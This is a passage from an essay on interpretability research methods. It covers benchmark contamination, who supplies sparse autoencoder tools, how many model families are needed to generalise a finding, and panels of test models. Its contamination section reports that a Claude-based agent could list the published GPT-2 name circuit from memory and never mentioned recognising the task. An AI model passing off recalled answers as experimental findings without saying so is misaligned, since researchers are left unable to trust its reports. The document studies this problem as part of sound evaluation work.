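### When the model has read the answer

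A well-known circuit becomes less useful for testing a system once the system's training data includes a description of that circuit. Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 that designs experiments to work out what each component of a circuit does. They compared its explanations with six published analyses, four of them on GPT-2 small or GPT-2 medium. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged whether the explanations matched.

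The agent did fairly well. But when the researchers asked Claude about the name circuit, it listed the heads by layer and number, including all three name-mover heads, and described their roles, all without running any experiments. GPT-5 also showed signs of recalling the circuit, so both the system under test and its judge may have had the answer in advance.

Haklay and colleagues tested how much the agent relied on memory by mixing shuffled results in with its real experimental results. Its performance fell substantially once more than 70% of the results were shuffled, which would not have happened if Claude had only been reciting. Smaller shares did little damage, perhaps because memory helped or because the agent could still see the pattern.

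Such recall is easy to miss because Claude did not mention recognising the task during the analysis, and most of its explanations did not use the published terms. It could also guess plausible mechanisms for circuits it showed no sign of remembering.

New prompts offer little protection against memorisation. The benchmark's private test set uses names and objects absent from the public data, but the circuit in GPT-2 small is the same. Retraining the model from another random seed would help more, because the numbering of heads would change and a memorised list of heads would be wrong. An agent could still guess that the new model has name movers, so researchers would also need tests on unpublished mechanisms.

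### Who supplies the tools

Developers influence what academics study by releasing research tools along with a model. Few university groups could easily match Google DeepMind's SAE collections for Gemma or Alibaba's for Qwen, so a student choosing a model has a good reason to pick one of these families.

Developers don't fully control this choice. On Neuronpedia, the SAEs for Llama come from groups outside Meta, including Goodfire, EleutherAI and the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. One researcher, David Chanin, has contributed SAEs for versions of Gemma, Qwen and Olmo. But outsiders need open weights, and they are likely to choose models that already interest other researchers.

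The available tools affect which layers and methods researchers study, as well as which models. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi chose layer 8 of GPT-2 small partly because Neuronpedia describes that layer's features particularly thoroughly. Mueller and colleagues used only the public SAE collections for Gemma and Llama, so their comparison has no SAE results for Qwen. They found that SAE features were no better than ordinary neurons for isolating the concepts they tested. That may be true of SAEs in general, but the evidence comes from two collections, and any weakness in their training would affect every study that uses them.

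### How much more families would tell us

With limited time, researchers must choose between studying one model thoroughly and checking a finding in many. A simple calculation shows what breadth can achieve. Suppose a finding fails in a share *p* of all model families, and a researcher tests *k* families chosen at random. The probability that it holds in every one is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share of failures that is still compatible with the result at the 95% confidence level:

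*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*)

| Families tested, with no failures | Upper bound on the share where the finding fails |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 59 | 5% |

Success in three families is therefore compatible with failure in most others. The first few added families help the most. Going from three families to ten lowers the bound by 37 percentage points, but going from ten to 14 lowers it by only about 7. A single failure among 14 would raise the bound from 19% to about 30%.

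The calculation assumes that every test gives the right answer, which is more likely when researchers study each family in depth. Suppose a quick test finds the mechanism whenever it is present but also reports it in 30% of the families that lack it. The test would then detect only 70% of real failures, so the researcher must divide the bound by 0.7. Success in 14 families would give a bound of 28%, slightly worse than the 26% from ten families with a perfect test. If the quick test reported the mechanism in every model, testing more families would not lower the bound.

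Real samples of models also aren't random, since researchers choose models for practical reasons and cannot choose closed ones. Studies may also be easier to publish when a mechanism appears than when it doesn't.

The families also aren't independent. Developers train on much of the same web text, copy each other's designs, and sometimes start from another developer's weights, as DeepSeek did with its distilled models. The 36-model steering study covered 14 families from eight developers. If families from the same developer count as one, the bound for a finding that held in all of them would rise from 19% to 31%. Even the 31% bound assumes that the eight developers are a random sample.

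These percentages are best understood as optimistic limits, since they assume ideal conditions. Even under those conditions, a few successes establish little. If a researcher deliberately chooses families that differ in design and training data, success in all of them may be more informative than the formula implies, but there is no simple way to calculate how much more.

### Combining depth and breadth

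One solution is to study a shared model in detail and then test the main predictions on a fixed panel of other models. For example, repeating "Mary" confuses GPT-2 small, as researchers would predict from its circuit, and they could check dozens of models for the same weakness without locating any attention heads. A model with the weakness might still use a different mechanism, but one without it would be a good candidate for closer study.

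The benchmark's four models already work as a small panel. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition built on the benchmark, in which outside entrants' new methods for locating concepts brought substantial improvements. Organisers could keep one model secret until everyone had submitted, to reduce the risk that entrants tune their methods to the panel. They should also report results separately for each model, since an average would hide the contrast between GPT-2 small and Qwen.

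A panel should include at least one model with a known mechanism that researchers built in. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to do the name task with a specified circuit, then measured how well each method separated the circuit's edges from the others. A perfect method would score 1, and random selection scored 0.44. Patching every edge, the best method on GPT-2 small, scored 0.28, which is worse than random. A designed circuit may differ from one that forms in ordinary training, so models like this should supplement ordinarily trained models, not replace them.

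A panel of models can show how widely a finding holds, but the models differ in too many ways for researchers to tell why it fails in some of them. To isolate a cause, researchers need matched models that differ in one respect, such as the proposed pairs with multi-head and grouped-query attention. Pythia's repeated training runs already let them test the effect of the random seed.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) investigates the random-reward results by comparing two snapshots of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, one from pre-training and one from a later training stage. Both were trained on the same written attempts with the same random rewards, but their results differed, so the difference must come from their earlier training. A comparison between Qwen and Llama could not have shown this, because the two families differ in much more than one stage of training.
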